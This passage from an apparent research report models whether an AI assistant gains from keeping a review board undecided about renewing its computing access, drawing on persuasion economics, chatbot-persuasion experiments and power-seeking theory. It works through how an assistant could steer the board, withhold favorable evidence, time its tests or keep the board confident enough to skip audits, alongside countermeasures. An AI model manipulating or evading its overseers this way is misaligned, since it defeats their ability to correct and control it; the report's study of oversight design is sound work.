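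The coming reversal does restrain the supervisor. Chen and Liu point out that too much optimism before the date makes the student harder to discourage afterward, so the supervisor has to control what the student believes when the date arrives. Entrenchment is harmful here because the supervisor will later want the opposite. But the supervisor knows from the start when that will happen, so the restraint is part of a fixed plan. Unlike the uncertain agent of premise 3, the supervisor does not need to be ready for either outcome.

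The supervisor does not generally keep the student near indifference either. The student must do at least as well as he would without the supervisor's information, but this participation constraint binds only if he starts out too pessimistic to work until the date unaided. A very optimistic student is better off with the information he receives. If the supervisor cannot commit to a plan, a pessimistic student does worse than the optimistic one. In the equilibrium that Chen and Liu construct, bad news comes out gradually, and the pessimistic student is just willing to continue at each moment.

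### Who keeps the surplus

In most of these models, the overseer is left indifferent because the agent takes whatever value the overseer could have gained. Negotiators do the same when they make an offer barely better than no deal. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov 2022) describes a case much like the review board's. A startup wants an investor to keep funding it for as long as possible, and the investor can cut the funding for good. If the project is promising, the startup commits to report only its completion, and it delays that report to extract as much surplus as it can. If the project is less promising, the startup also commits to tell the investor if it hasn't reached a first milestone, such as a prototype, by a set deadline, and it makes that deadline as late as the investor will accept.

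Repeated decisions produce a similar result. In *Contracting over Persistent Information*, Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues (2021) consider a service provider that uses information to get one customer to buy as often as possible. Under the provider's best contract, the customer is indifferent between buying and refusing whenever the provider recommends a purchase. He may even think the purchase is a bad deal in itself and buy only for the information he will receive later. In that case, his indifference is little guide to how close his belief is to the point at which he would buy for the purchase alone.

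An overseer with more bargaining power can avoid being left indifferent. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) compares versions of a model in which a company researches a drug and a regulator approves or rejects it. If the company controls the research, it stops as soon as the regulator is barely willing to approve. If the company cannot stop without abandoning the drug, the regulator can hold out for more evidence and gets the best outcome available to it. Stopping as soon as the regulator is barely willing to approve would also fail if delay hurt the regulator and it could decide at any time. The regulator would then decide immediately, because the evidence would be worth nothing to it.

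The board could protect itself by committing to a stricter standard. Suppose it promised to renew only if the chance of a fault was 10% or less, although it would be willing to renew at anything up to 20%. Starting from 30%, the assistant's best test would lower the board's estimate to 10% with probability 78% and prove a fault otherwise. The board's expected loss would fall from 0.7 to 0.31. An observer would still find the board's estimate exactly at the official standard most of the time, but the board would strictly prefer renewal there instead of being indifferent.

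Overseers can also drift toward a threshold through their own errors. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) examines base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to prior beliefs. People who make this error drift toward 50% even when the agent shows them nothing, and an agent that needs them to reach 50% does better by persuading them in two steps than in one. A board at 10% that gave its prior odds half their proper weight, by taking their square root, would move to 25% with no new evidence.

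So an overseer's indifference, by itself, is poor evidence that an agent values its options. If the board starts at 30% and ends at 20%, that shift could come from an assistant that always wants renewal or from one that wants to be able to bring about either decision easily.

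## When an agent that is unsure what it will want gains from an undecided overseer

Two small models, devised for this report, illustrate when an agent that is unsure what it will want would gain from an undecided overseer. In each, the agent will want action A with probability p and action B otherwise, and it finds out which just before the overseer decides. In the review board example, A is renewing the assistant's access to computing power and B is suspending it. In Model 1, the agent can, with effort, push the overseer's belief in either direction. In Model 2, the overseer is rational and responds only to honest evidence.

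### Model 1: a belief the agent can push

Model 1 measures belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Let x be the distance between the board's log-odds and its threshold, positive when the board would renew the assistant and negative when it would suspend it. The threshold is a 20% chance of a fault, so x is 0.06 for a board at 19%, 1.56 at 5%, 2.51 at 2% and −1.79 at 60%.

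Before the vote, outside news shifts x by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 1, a typical shift multiplies or divides the odds of a fault by about 2.7. The assistant then learns which decision it wants. If the board is on the wrong side, the assistant pushes it back to the threshold at a cost of c per unit. A board at the threshold does what the assistant wants.

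With probability p the assistant will want renewal, and it will then pay for each unit by which the board has ended up on the suspension side. That distance averages σφ(z) − x(1 − Φ(z)), where z = x/σ, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Otherwise it will pay for each unit on the renewal side, which averages σφ(z) + xΦ(z). Weighting the two averages by p and 1 − p gives the expected steering cost:

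cσ[φ(z) + z(Φ(z) − p)].

The same formula appears in the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. Rossi, in *The Newsvendor problem*, derives the seller's expected cost, which matches the formula if each unsold unit costs (1 − p)c and each missing unit costs pc. In Rossi's example, demand averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, an unsold unit costs $1 and a missing one costs $4. The best order is 6.68, which is above average demand because a missing unit costs more than an unsold one. Similarly, an assistant that will probably want renewal is better off with a board that leans toward renewal.

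A small increase in x changes the expected cost by c(Φ(z) − p) per unit, so the cost is lowest where Φ(z) = p. At that point, the board is as likely to favor renewal at the vote as the assistant is to want it.

If p is 0.5, the best position for the agent is x = 0, exact indifference. If p is 0.9, the best position is 1.28σ on the renewal side, where the expected cost is 0.18cσ, compared with 0.40cσ at the threshold. With σ at 1, a board in that position puts the chance of a fault at 6.5%. If p is 0.99, the board estimate that suits the agent best falls to 2.4%, which amounts to entrenchment. So an agent can value flexibility in the way the indifference hypothesis supposes and still prefer a fairly convinced overseer, unless it is about equally likely to want either decision.

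Even odds are necessary only because outside news can move the board. With p at 0.9, the best estimate for the board to hold is 1.9% if σ is 2 and 11.6% if σ is 0.5, and it approaches the 20% threshold as σ shrinks to zero. A board that no news can move will stay at the threshold, where either decision takes no effort, so the assistant needs no margin. Kunievsky's elite is in the same position as this assistant, so an even split is best for it even when it will probably want the same policy again.

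### When it pays to move the overseer in advance

The assistant may prefer a board at the threshold but not find it worthwhile to move it there. Suppose moving the board costs c per unit, both today and before the vote. Moving it one unit today reduces the expected later cost by at most c times the gap between Φ(z) and p. Both are probabilities strictly between zero and one, so the gap is less than one and the reduction is always less than c. Moving the board in advance is therefore never worthwhile if there is only one later decision.

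For example, suppose a board is at 5%, with p = 0.5 and σ = 1. If the assistant waits, its expected cost is 0.80c. Moving the board to the threshold would lower that to 0.40c, but the move itself would cost 1.56c.

*Kinked Adjustment Costs and Aggregate Dynamics* (Bertola and Caballero, 1990) explains why people often leave things alone when the cost of a change is proportional to its size. A small correction may not be worth making if conditions may soon reverse and undoing it would be costly. For instance, a firm should not hire a worker just before its need for staff stops growing, because it would bear the costs of both hiring and firing someone who had hardly worked.

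An early push is more attractive if it serves several decisions. Suppose the assistant can change the board's general view of it, and that view will be the starting point for the next m votes. Any push the assistant makes for a particular vote wears off afterward, and the news before each vote is independent. An early push now saves up to m times as much, so it pays whenever the gap between Φ(z) and p is larger than 1/m. The assistant leaves the board alone inside the band

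|Φ(z) − p| ≤ 1/m.

This is a band of inaction like the one Dixit found for firms entering and leaving markets. For an assistant whose p is 0.5, the band extends 0.97σ on either side of the threshold if the push serves three votes and 0.25σ if it serves ten. If the push serves one or two votes, the band covers every possible belief. When σ is 1, the assistant leaves the board alone if the board's estimate of the chance of a fault is in the following ranges.

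| Chance that the assistant will want renewal | Push serves 3 votes | Push serves 10 votes | Push serves 30 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% to 40% | 16% to 24% | 19% to 21% |
| 90% | below 17% | below 10% | 5% to 8% |
| 99% | below 14% | below 7% | below 4% |

When the board's estimate is outside the range, the assistant does best to move it only to the nearest edge. With p at 0.5 and ten votes to come, a board whose estimate is 5% would cost the assistant 8.0c in total if it did nothing now. Raising the estimate to 16% would reduce the total to 5.4c, including the early push. Raising it to 20% would bring the total to 5.5c, because the move from 16% to 20% costs more than it saves. If every intervention also carried a fixed cost, such as a risk of discovery, the assistant would intervene less often but move the estimate further each time. Bertola and Caballero describe this pattern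 for firms that pay a lump sum whenever they adjust.

Only four of these ranges have a lower limit above zero, below which the assistant would raise the board's doubts. They are the three in the 50% row and the one in the 90% row for thirty votes. A board that is convinced the assistant is sound will almost certainly favor renewal at every vote, so one unit of added doubt saves c each time the assistant wants suspension. Adding that doubt yields a net gain only if m(1 − p) is greater than one, meaning the assistant expects to want suspension more than once. An agent that expects to want an unfavorable decision at most once has no reason to raise doubts about itself, however firmly its overseer trusts it.

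The number of decisions an agent can influence by persuading its overseers once depends on how long the effect lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed participants for longer than earlier studies of persuasion by conversational AI, which had followed up after one and two months. The board votes every quarter, so an effect that lasted two months might fade before a second vote.

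### Cheaper persuasion and the shape of the steering cost

The band does not depend on c, which measures how much effort persuasion takes. Lowering c reduces the effort of pushing the board now and later by the same proportion, so the assistant has no more reason to act early. Kunievsky, in contrast, predicts that easier persuasion will bring opinion to the middle faster.

Part of the difference is that Kunievsky's elite can give up. Model 1 assumes that the assistant always pushes the board far enough to get the decision it wants, but if that decision is worth only H, the assistant will not make a push that costs more than H. Suppose there is no outside news, and the board is so convinced that changing a single vote would not be worth the cost. If m(1 − p) is greater than one, the assistant will pull the board back to the threshold only if x is less than m(1 − p)H/c. With four votes to come,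 p at 0.5 and H equal to c, that limit is 2, so the assistant leaves a board at 2% alone. If the cost of persuasion halves, the limit rises to 4 and the assistant brings the board to the threshold. Higher stakes also raise the limit, and Kunievsky similarly finds that an elite with more at stake, or more patience, intervenes from a wider range of starting opinions.

How the cost rises with the size of the push matters more than how high it is. If each additional unit of push costs more than the last and the first costs almost nothing, the agent nearly always has a reason to make at least a small early push. Bertola and Caballero note that such costs lead to continual partial adjustment, whereas firms and consumers change their prices, workforces and durable goods only occasionally. This is a reason to doubt that costs rise smoothly in economic settings, though persuasion could be different.

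In *The Cost of Information*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) give the best argument for a constant cost per unit of log-odds. They assume that the cost of running two independent experiments is the sum of their separate costs, and that running an experiment with probability one half costs half as much as running it for certain. With two more technical conditions, these assumptions imply that an experiment's cost is a weighted sum of its expected log-likelihood ratios. Surveying 20 customers then costs twice as much as surveying 10. Pomatto and colleagues acknowledge that this will not always hold, since customers may be hard to find or a large survey may bring economies of scale. Either exception could apply to an assistant, which might run out of convincing tests or might build a testing system once and reuse it with little extra effort.

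Their argument supports only part of Model 1. An honest experiment moves log-odds toward the truth on average, while the assistant in Model 1 chooses which way they move. A sound assistant could make the board doubt it only by selecting or slanting its evidence, and only if the board took that evidence at face value. Model 1 therefore describes overseers who do not fully allow for the agent's motives.

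### Model 2: a rational overseer

In Model 2, the overseer is as rational as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. It assigns probability μ to A being the right action and chooses A when that probability exceeds a threshold μ*. Once the agent learns which action it wants, it designs the honest test that makes the overseer most likely to choose that action.

If μ is below μ*, the overseer will choose B without any help. An agent that wants A can get it with probability μ/μ*, by the same reasoning that gives the prosecutor 60 convictions out of 100. If μ is above μ*, the agent can have A for certain and can get B with probability (1 − μ)/(1 − μ*). Before it knows what it wants, its chance of getting its way is therefore

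- pμ/μ* + (1 − p) when μ is below μ*
- p + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/(1 − μ*) when μ is above μ*.

When p and μ* are both 0.5, the agent's chance of getting the decision it wants is 1 if the overseer's belief is 0.5, 0.8 if it is 0.3 and 0.6 if it is 0.9. For the review board, μ is the probability that the assistant is sound, and μ* is 80%. An assistant equally likely to want either decision gets its way 55% of the time if the board puts the chance of a fault at 2%, 75% of the time if the board puts it at 10% and 97.5% of the time if the board puts it at 19%.

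The agent's chance of getting its way is highest at the threshold for every p, because no outside news arrives in this version of the model. How much the agent loses away from the threshold depends on p. An assistant that will want renewal 99% of the time still gets its way 99.1% of the time from a board at 2%, so an undecided board would raise its chance by less than one percentage point.

### Why the rational overseer hears nothing

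An agent in Model 2 would like its overseer to be at the threshold, but it cannot gain by trying to put the overseer there early. As the overseer's belief increases, the agent's chance of getting its way rises in a straight line to the threshold and then falls in another straight line. This graph is concave, so a line drawn between any two points on it never passes above it. Since a rational overseer's possible beliefs after a test average out to its present belief, the agent's average chance after the test cannot exceed its present chance.

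Suppose the board is at 10%, where the assistant's chance is 75%. An early test might be equally likely to clear the assistant or to raise the board's estimate to 20%. The assistant's chance would be 50% if it were cleared and 100% if the estimate rose, which averages 75%. If the test instead had a 25% chance of raising the estimate to 40% and otherwise cleared the assistant, the average would be only 59%. Evidence hurts the assistant here when it could push the board across its threshold, and it hurts most when the board is already near that threshold. An audit that revealed the truth to a board at 19% would cut the assistant's chance from 97.5% to 50%.

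To preserve its options, an agent that can test whenever it likes should therefore stay silent until it knows what it wants. Silence preserves an overseer's indecision but does not create it, so a board that starts at 2% stays there, even though the assistant would be nearly twice as likely to get its way with a board at 20%.

The result also holds when the overseer learns from outside sources as well as from the agent. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) study this case in *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information*. In an online appendix, they prove that a payoff that is concave in the overseer's belief remains concave when any kind of outside signal is still to come, so early evidence still cannot help the agent.

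But outside news can change which overseer the agent prefers. Suppose there is an even chance that an audit will reveal the truth before the vote, and the assistant has a 90% chance of wanting renewal. It will get its way 87% of the time with a board at 20%, and 90% of the time with a board already certain that the assistant is sound. Without the audit, the figures would be 100% and 90%. As in Model 1, enough news makes an agent that leans toward one decision prefer a convinced overseer.

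Silence is less attractive when the agent also gains from what the overseer does in the meantime. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a model by the economist Jeffrey Ely in which a fact changes over time and an informed party influences a series of actions. The best messages in that model balance present influence against the ability to persuade later. *Markovian Persuasion with Two States* (2022) compares two ways to bring a drifting belief to a chosen level. The informed party can say nothing until the belief gets there, or repeatedly release partial information, so that the belief either jumps to the chosen level or returns to where it was. Repeated release is quicker. An AI assistant that changed with every software update might have a similar reason to speak to the board overseeing it.

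Silence may also fail with an overseer who does not reason by Bayes' rule. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* considers people who give too much weight to their prior beliefs. If the agent says nothing, their beliefs drift away from the 50% threshold and become harder to change. A test that leaves them either certain or at exactly 50% avoids this problem, because overweighting the prior does not shift those beliefs. In Model 2, this test would preserve the agent's chance of getting either action, so an agent with such an overseer should test early.

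### Other reasons for silence and delay

An agent may know what it wants and still stay silent because it is unsure what will happen. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, study a manager who always wants a higher share price, may hold private information about the firm, and doesn't know what upcoming public news will be. Disclosure is irreversible, so a manager who discloses gives up what *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) describes as the option to stay silent in case very favorable public news arrives. In one version of the model, firms stop making voluntary disclosures for a period before the public news. Bad news can then trigger disclosure.

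This strategy depends on investors not knowing whether the manager has any information. If they know the manager has some, they treat silence as a bad sign. Managers with the best news then disclose it, those with the next best follow, and eventually everyone discloses. Model 2 avoids this problem because its agent is assumed to have no private evidence and to learn each test result along with the overseer. An AI system that has already seen its own test results would be more like the manager, and its board might draw conclusions from any results it left out.

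Those conclusions would be harder to draw if the assistant did not know which decision it would want. Investors distrust silence because they know the manager would gladly report good news. But an assistant that is equally likely to want either decision may have a reason to hide good news. If it had proof that it was sound, showing that proof to a board at 10% would cut its chance of getting its way from 75% to 50%. An assistant that always wanted renewal would lose nothing by showing the proof, and would gain if unfavorable outside news might otherwise reach the board. Withholding favorable evidence is an easier way to keep the board in doubt than producing unfavorable evidence, and it is almost as distinctive.

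A deadline can also lead an agent that already knows what it wants to keep its overseer uncertain. In one of Bizzotto and colleagues' examples, a lawyer wants to become a partner at a firm that must promote or fire her within a fixed number of years. The firm can decide early or wait to see how she performs. At first it wants strong evidence before promoting her, because it can expect to learn much more by waiting. As the deadline approaches, it has less left to learn and accepts weaker evidence. The lawyer may therefore spend the early years on easy settlements, which reveal little about her ability, and try to persuade the firm near the end.

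Waiting is also risky for her, because good outside news might convince the firm more thoroughly than she needs and so reduce her chance of winning promotion on weak evidence. Bizzotto and colleagues find that she will persuade the firm at once if the outside news can only prove her good. She may keep the firm uncertain if the news can only prove her bad, but only when the news is moderately informative and the deadline is fairly close. In some cases, she does this with two or three periods left but persuades the firm immediately with four or more.

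### Predictions that could tell the motives apart

An assistant that stays near the threshold to preserve its options should respond to changes that would not matter to one that is only extracting the board's surplus. Both should also behave differently from an assistant trying to entrench its position. The table gives the two models' predictions and the results on surplus extraction. It shows the option motive at even odds, where it is easiest to recognize.

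| Change | Preserving options | Extracting surplus | Entrenching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant learns that it will always want renewal | Stops favoring the threshold and starts favoring a convinced board | No change | No change |
| More outside news arrives before each vote | Still favors the threshold but tolerates a wider range | Tests later or leaves a margin on the renewal side | Pushes the board further toward renewal |
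| One push serves more votes | Brings the board closer to the threshold from either side | Has no reason to bring a favorable board closer | Pushes the board further toward renewal |

The last row gives the sharpest contrast for a board that the assistant can push. With σ at 1, an options-preserving assistant facing a board at 5% would raise the estimate to 9% if the push served three votes, 16% if it served ten and 19% if it served thirty. With ten votes ahead, an assistant that always wanted renewal would leave that board alone, because in Model 1 it stops lowering the estimate at 6.5%. With a hundred votes ahead, it would lower the estimate to 2.4%.

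At p = 0.9, an assistant that values flexibility behaves almost like one that entrenches itself. With thirty votes ahead, it would push a board's estimate from 19% down to 8%. It would reveal its interest in flexibility only if the board started below 5%, in which case it would raise the estimate slightly. The absence of visible attempts by an agent to raise doubts about itself is therefore weak evidence that it does not care about flexibility.

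With a rational board, an options-preserving assistant and one that always wanted renewal would behave differently only just before the vote. Neither would give a board whose estimate was 10% any information before then. If the options-preserving assistant then turned out to want suspension, it would run a test that cleared it half the time and otherwise raised the estimate to 20%, where the board would suspend it. The other assistant would run no test, because the board would already renew its access. Surplus extraction would not easily explain a series of votes in which an assistant's tests sometimes led the board to suspend it when the board would otherwise have renewed its access. An honest assistant that tested itself regularly might produce the same record, but its tests would not depend on whether suspension suited its objective.

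An experimenter could test the first row by giving identical assistants the same board and evidence, while varying only what they know about their future. Some would learn that the laboratory had canceled its plan to retrain every assistant in service, which removes the reason to want suspension. The others would learn that the plan was still undecided. If both groups treated the board the same way, uncertainty about what they will want could not explain their behavior.

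## Whether undecided overseers are cheap to steer, and for whom

The hypothesis requires that undecided overseers take less effort to steer (premise 2) and that this advantage persists after the overseer and third parties respond to it (premise 5). Recent experiments on persuasion by chatbots bear on premise 2, but their participants were members of the public and students, not review boards.

### Shifts in opinion and changes of decision

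Suppose a conversation moves two people 10 points each toward supporting a policy, on a 100-point scale with 50 as the midpoint. Someone who started at 45 changes sides, but someone who started at 20 does not. Premise 2 is about changing sides, so measuring how far opinions shift is not enough to test it.

Undecided people do not seem especially easy to persuade, judging by how far their opinions shift. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with language models that argued for a position on a political issue. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. Opponents had more room to move, which may explain part of the difference.

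*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around three national elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. The ballot experiment comes closest to isolating undecided voters. Talking with the AI moved strong opponents 14.8 points toward "yes" and strong supporters 5.6 points toward "no". The 193 voters with less extreme views had no control group, but those who heard the case for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case for "no". If both cases were equally effective, each moved these voters by about 11 points, which is between the shifts for strong supporters and strong opponents.

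The results differ when researchers count decisions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-choice reasoning questions, then had an AI adviser argue against one of their answers. In two experiments with 251 students, the adviser challenged an answer the student was unsure of, and 79% of students switched in one experiment and 89% in the other. In a third experiment, it challenged the correct answer each student was surest of, and 42% of those who talked with it switched.

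Confidence moved by similar amounts in all three experiments, by 33 and about 45 points for the unsure students and 39 points for the confident ones. On a scale where 50 means undecided and 100 means certain of the original answer, unsure students in the first experiment started at about 60 on average and ended well past 50. The confident students started at about 98 and ended at 59, still favoring their original answer. This is good evidence for premise 2, though the unsure and confident students were in separate experiments that used different questions.

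But unsure people may also switch by chance. Jones and colleagues assumed that someone with no confidence would do so half the time, which implies a chance rate of 40% for the unsure students in the first experiment and about 3% for the confident ones. On that assumption, the adviser raised the switching rate by about 39 percentage points in both groups. An agent may therefore get its way more often with an undecided overseer without having more influence.

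Confidence also protected people less from persuasion in a fourth experiment, which used a newer model, GPT-5. Participants were about 90% confident in the answers GPT-5 challenged, yet 90% of them switched if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 55% switched if it had been right in half of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI. If an AI system can change firm beliefs this easily, it has less need to keep people undecided.

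How much confidence protects people from being swayed depends on the adviser's reputation. When students learned after each of four consecutive conversations that the adviser had been wrong, the adviser still changed 61% of the unsure answers but only 21% of the confident ones. An agent that has lost credibility would therefore have more reason to want an undecided overseer.

Unsure students were also no harder to persuade of something false than of something true. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded them 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could easily be chance. This is closer to Model 1, in which the agent can push a belief in either direction, than to Model 2, in which only honest evidence works.

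Stated opinions can also be a poor guide to how close someone is to acting. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the petition, but signing increased most among those who did. Supporters who had not yet signed may have been the people nearest their threshold for signing, which would fit premise 2. An agent that knew only people's opinions would have misjudged who was near that threshold.

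*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggests that moderates were easier to convince and that people with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. This evidence is weaker because it comes from the researchers' reading of the conversations.

All of these effects fade substantially. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with one model remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the longest follow-up, in which the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

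If a push on the review board kept 40% of its strength at each of the next three quarterly votes, its total effect, counting the current vote, would equal about 2.2 full-strength pushes, and probably fewer because the effect continues to fade. In Model 1, with typical outside news, an assistant equally likely to want either decision would then leave the board alone when the board stood anywhere between about 4% and 58%. These experiments support the idea that undecided people are easier to steer at the moment of decision, but they give an agent little reason to make people undecided long beforehand.

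### What an undecided overseer gains by looking further

An overseer has most to gain from more evidence when it is nearly indifferent, as the review board example showed. More generally, suppose a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the overseer assigns probability μ to action A being right. Perfect information is then worth min(μ, 1 − μ), the chance that the likelier action is wrong. This is 0.5 when μ is 0.5 and 0.1 when μ is 0.9.

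Even a little evidence is valuable to an undecided overseer. In De Lara and Gossner's example, a person deciding whether to insure a possession receives news that is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of a loss by a small amount ε.

- If the person is confident that insurance is not worthwhile, the news is worth nothing, because neither version changes the decision.
- If the person is undecided, the value is proportional to ε.
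- If the person is already insured and can adjust the amount of cover, the value is proportional to ε², so news half as strong is worth a quarter as much.

The same pattern holds for the review board. When its estimate is 20%, news that will move the estimate to either 15% or 25% reduces the board's expected loss by 0.125, on a scale where a needless suspension is a loss of 1. When its estimate is 10%, news that will move the estimate to either 5% or 15% doesn't reduce the expected loss, because the board will renew either way. Adjustable cover corresponds to a board that sets the amount of computing power in fine steps. Such a board has no sharp threshold, so a little evidence changes its decision only a little, and an agent would have no point of indifference to aim for.

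De Lara and Gossner also consider someone who watches a continuous, noisy signal for a short time θ. For an undecided observer, the value of watching is proportional to √θ, which exceeds any fixed multiple of θ when θ is small enough. So if monitoring has a constant cost per minute and no set-up cost, an undecided board will always find some of it worthwhile. A confident board will find a brief look worthwhile only if it is watching for rare but decisive events. For example, a board whose estimate is 2% could still benefit from an incident-reporting system if a single report would raise that estimate above 20%.

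All this counts against premise 5 only if the overseer has the resources to get information that the agent does not supply. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount a bad adviser only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times changed 89% of the unsure answers, and one that had been right four times changed 90%. A board that learns about the assistant only through the assistant's own reports is in much the same position as the people who got no feedback.

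When an independent audit is available, its price limits how undecided the board can be before it buys one. For a board whose estimate q is below 20%, an audit that reveals the truth is worth 4q, the board's expected loss from renewing. The table shows the highest estimate, up to the threshold, at which the board would not buy the audit. It also shows how often an assistant equally likely to want either decision would get its way in Model 2 with a board at that estimate.

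| Price of the audit | Highest estimate without an audit | Assistant gets its way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 81% |
| 0.8 or more | 20% | 100% |

With an audit, the assistant would get its way only 50% of the time. A cheap audit therefore removes most of the assistant's benefit from an undecided board. But it also gives an assistant that can shift the board's belief a reason to keep the board too confident to order one, which is close to entrenchment. Audits on a fixed or random schedule avoid this problem, because the assistant cannot prevent them by reassuring the board, though the laboratory will sometimes pay for an audit when the board has little to learn.

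### Critics, rivals and chance

An undecided board is also easy for other people to steer. Suppose that when the board is at its threshold, whoever speaks last before the vote decides it. Suppose also that the assistant speaks last with probability r and that its rival always wants the opposite of what it wants. The assistant then gets its way with probability r. If nobody can move the board from renewal, the assistant gets its way with probability p, the chance that it will want renewal. It therefore does better with the undecided board only if r is greater than p. It must speak last more than half the time if p is 50%, and more than 90% of the time if p is 90%.

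A critic with a fixed aim is less of a problem for the assistant. If the critic always wants suspension, the assistant also gets its way whenever it wants suspension too. An assistant equally likely to want either decision then prefers the undecided board as long as it sometimes speaks last, however rarely. If it is 90% likely to want to avoid suspension (p = 90%), it needs the last word about 89% of the time. Outside news also makes exact indifference risky, and in both cases an assistant that leans strongly toward one decision gains little from a board that others can sway.

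The calculation treats the assistant and its critics as equally persuasive, which may be wrong when the critics are human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI systems shifted opinions more than championship debaters did, even after the debaters had practiced against the AI. The AI wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters in the first study wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. A board that limited the length and number of the assistant's submissions might therefore give human critics a fairer chance, although a rival AI system would not need these limits to compete.

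Critics can also weaken the assistant's persuasion without arguing about the decision itself. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people a chatbot's exact persuasive instructions before they talked with it reduced its effect by about 6 to 8 points. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, experimenters led some people to see a model as biased, and those people were less likely to call it persuasive. But a warning does not remove the effect. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did.

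### Default rules and deadlines

Institutions often settle doubtful cases by rule. The review board could adopt a rule to suspend when in doubt, renewing access only if it puts the probability of a fault at 5% or less, instead of 20% or less.

Like the stricter 10% standard, this rule makes an assistant that always wants renewal provide better evidence. It does so even when the board starts at 10%, where the assistant could otherwise get renewed by staying silent. In that case, the rule cuts the board's expected loss from 0.40 to 0.19.

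The rule has a different effect on an assistant that might want either decision. It lowers the point at which a little evidence changes the outcome, from 20% to 5%, and makes suspension easier to obtain. The next table compares how often an assistant equally likely to want either decision would get the one it wants in Model 2.

| Board's estimate of a fault | Renew up to 20% | Renew up to 5% |
|---|---|---|
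| 2% | 55% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 97% |
| 19% | 97.5% | 93% |
| 30% | 94% | 87% |

At 2% or 10%, the rule makes the board more useful to this assistant, because a modest doubt is enough for suspension. Any rule that turns a belief into one of two actions has a threshold, and an agent that wants to keep both actions available will favor beliefs near it. The rule does change the harm from mistakes, because more of them will be needless suspensions and fewer will be faults left running, which are more serious.

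The board could instead suspend the assistant and order an independent audit whenever the board's estimate stayed between 10% and 30% for two votes in a row. An assistant that wanted renewal would then have a reason to resolve the board's doubts, and one that had created those doubts would face an investigation. But an assistant that wanted suspension could get it by keeping the estimate in that range, so the rule would work best if the audit also looked for evidence that the assistant had withheld or distorted its results.

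Deadlines have a similar weakness if missing them triggers an automatic outcome. If access lapses unless the board votes to renew it, an assistant that wants suspension needs only to prevent a decision. But an early deadline can also remove the value of waiting. Suppose the board makes a binding decision every March for the whole year, while the assistant learns only in December whether the laboratory will retrain assistants in service. The assistant must then try to influence the board before it knows which decision it will want. If retraining is as likely as not, the assistant will get the decision it turns out to want half the time, whatever the board believes in March, so an undecided board gives it no advantage.

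The laboratory would lose some flexibility under this arrangement, because it could not respond to an incident in June. It could keep much of that flexibility by letting the board reopen its decision, but only on evidence from sources the assistant does not control.

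## What instrumental convergence results imply

So far, the argument has depended on the agent having a particular reason to want either decision, such as the laboratory's unsettled plan to retrain every assistant in service. A more general reason might come from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. If keeping options open is one of those means, nearly any capable agent might benefit from an overseer who could still decide either way.

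*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits the instrumental convergence thesis mainly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The most obvious example of a convergent means is self-preservation, because an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue goals such as fetching coffee or making paperclips. Other proposed examples are keeping one's final goals unchanged, acquiring resources and information, improving one's own reasoning, and keeping one's options open.

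Bostrom infers that because these things would be useful to many agents, many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth. Similarly, having an overseer who is easy to sway may be useful to an agent, but making the overseer easy to sway may not be worth the effort. In Model 1, moving the board in advance was never worthwhile when only one decision followed.

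### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalizes part of the thesis. In its model, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward one step later counts 99% as much. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward.

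Their measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent could earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over a chosen range of reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. POWER therefore measures how well the agent could do from the next step onward, averaged over many possible goals.

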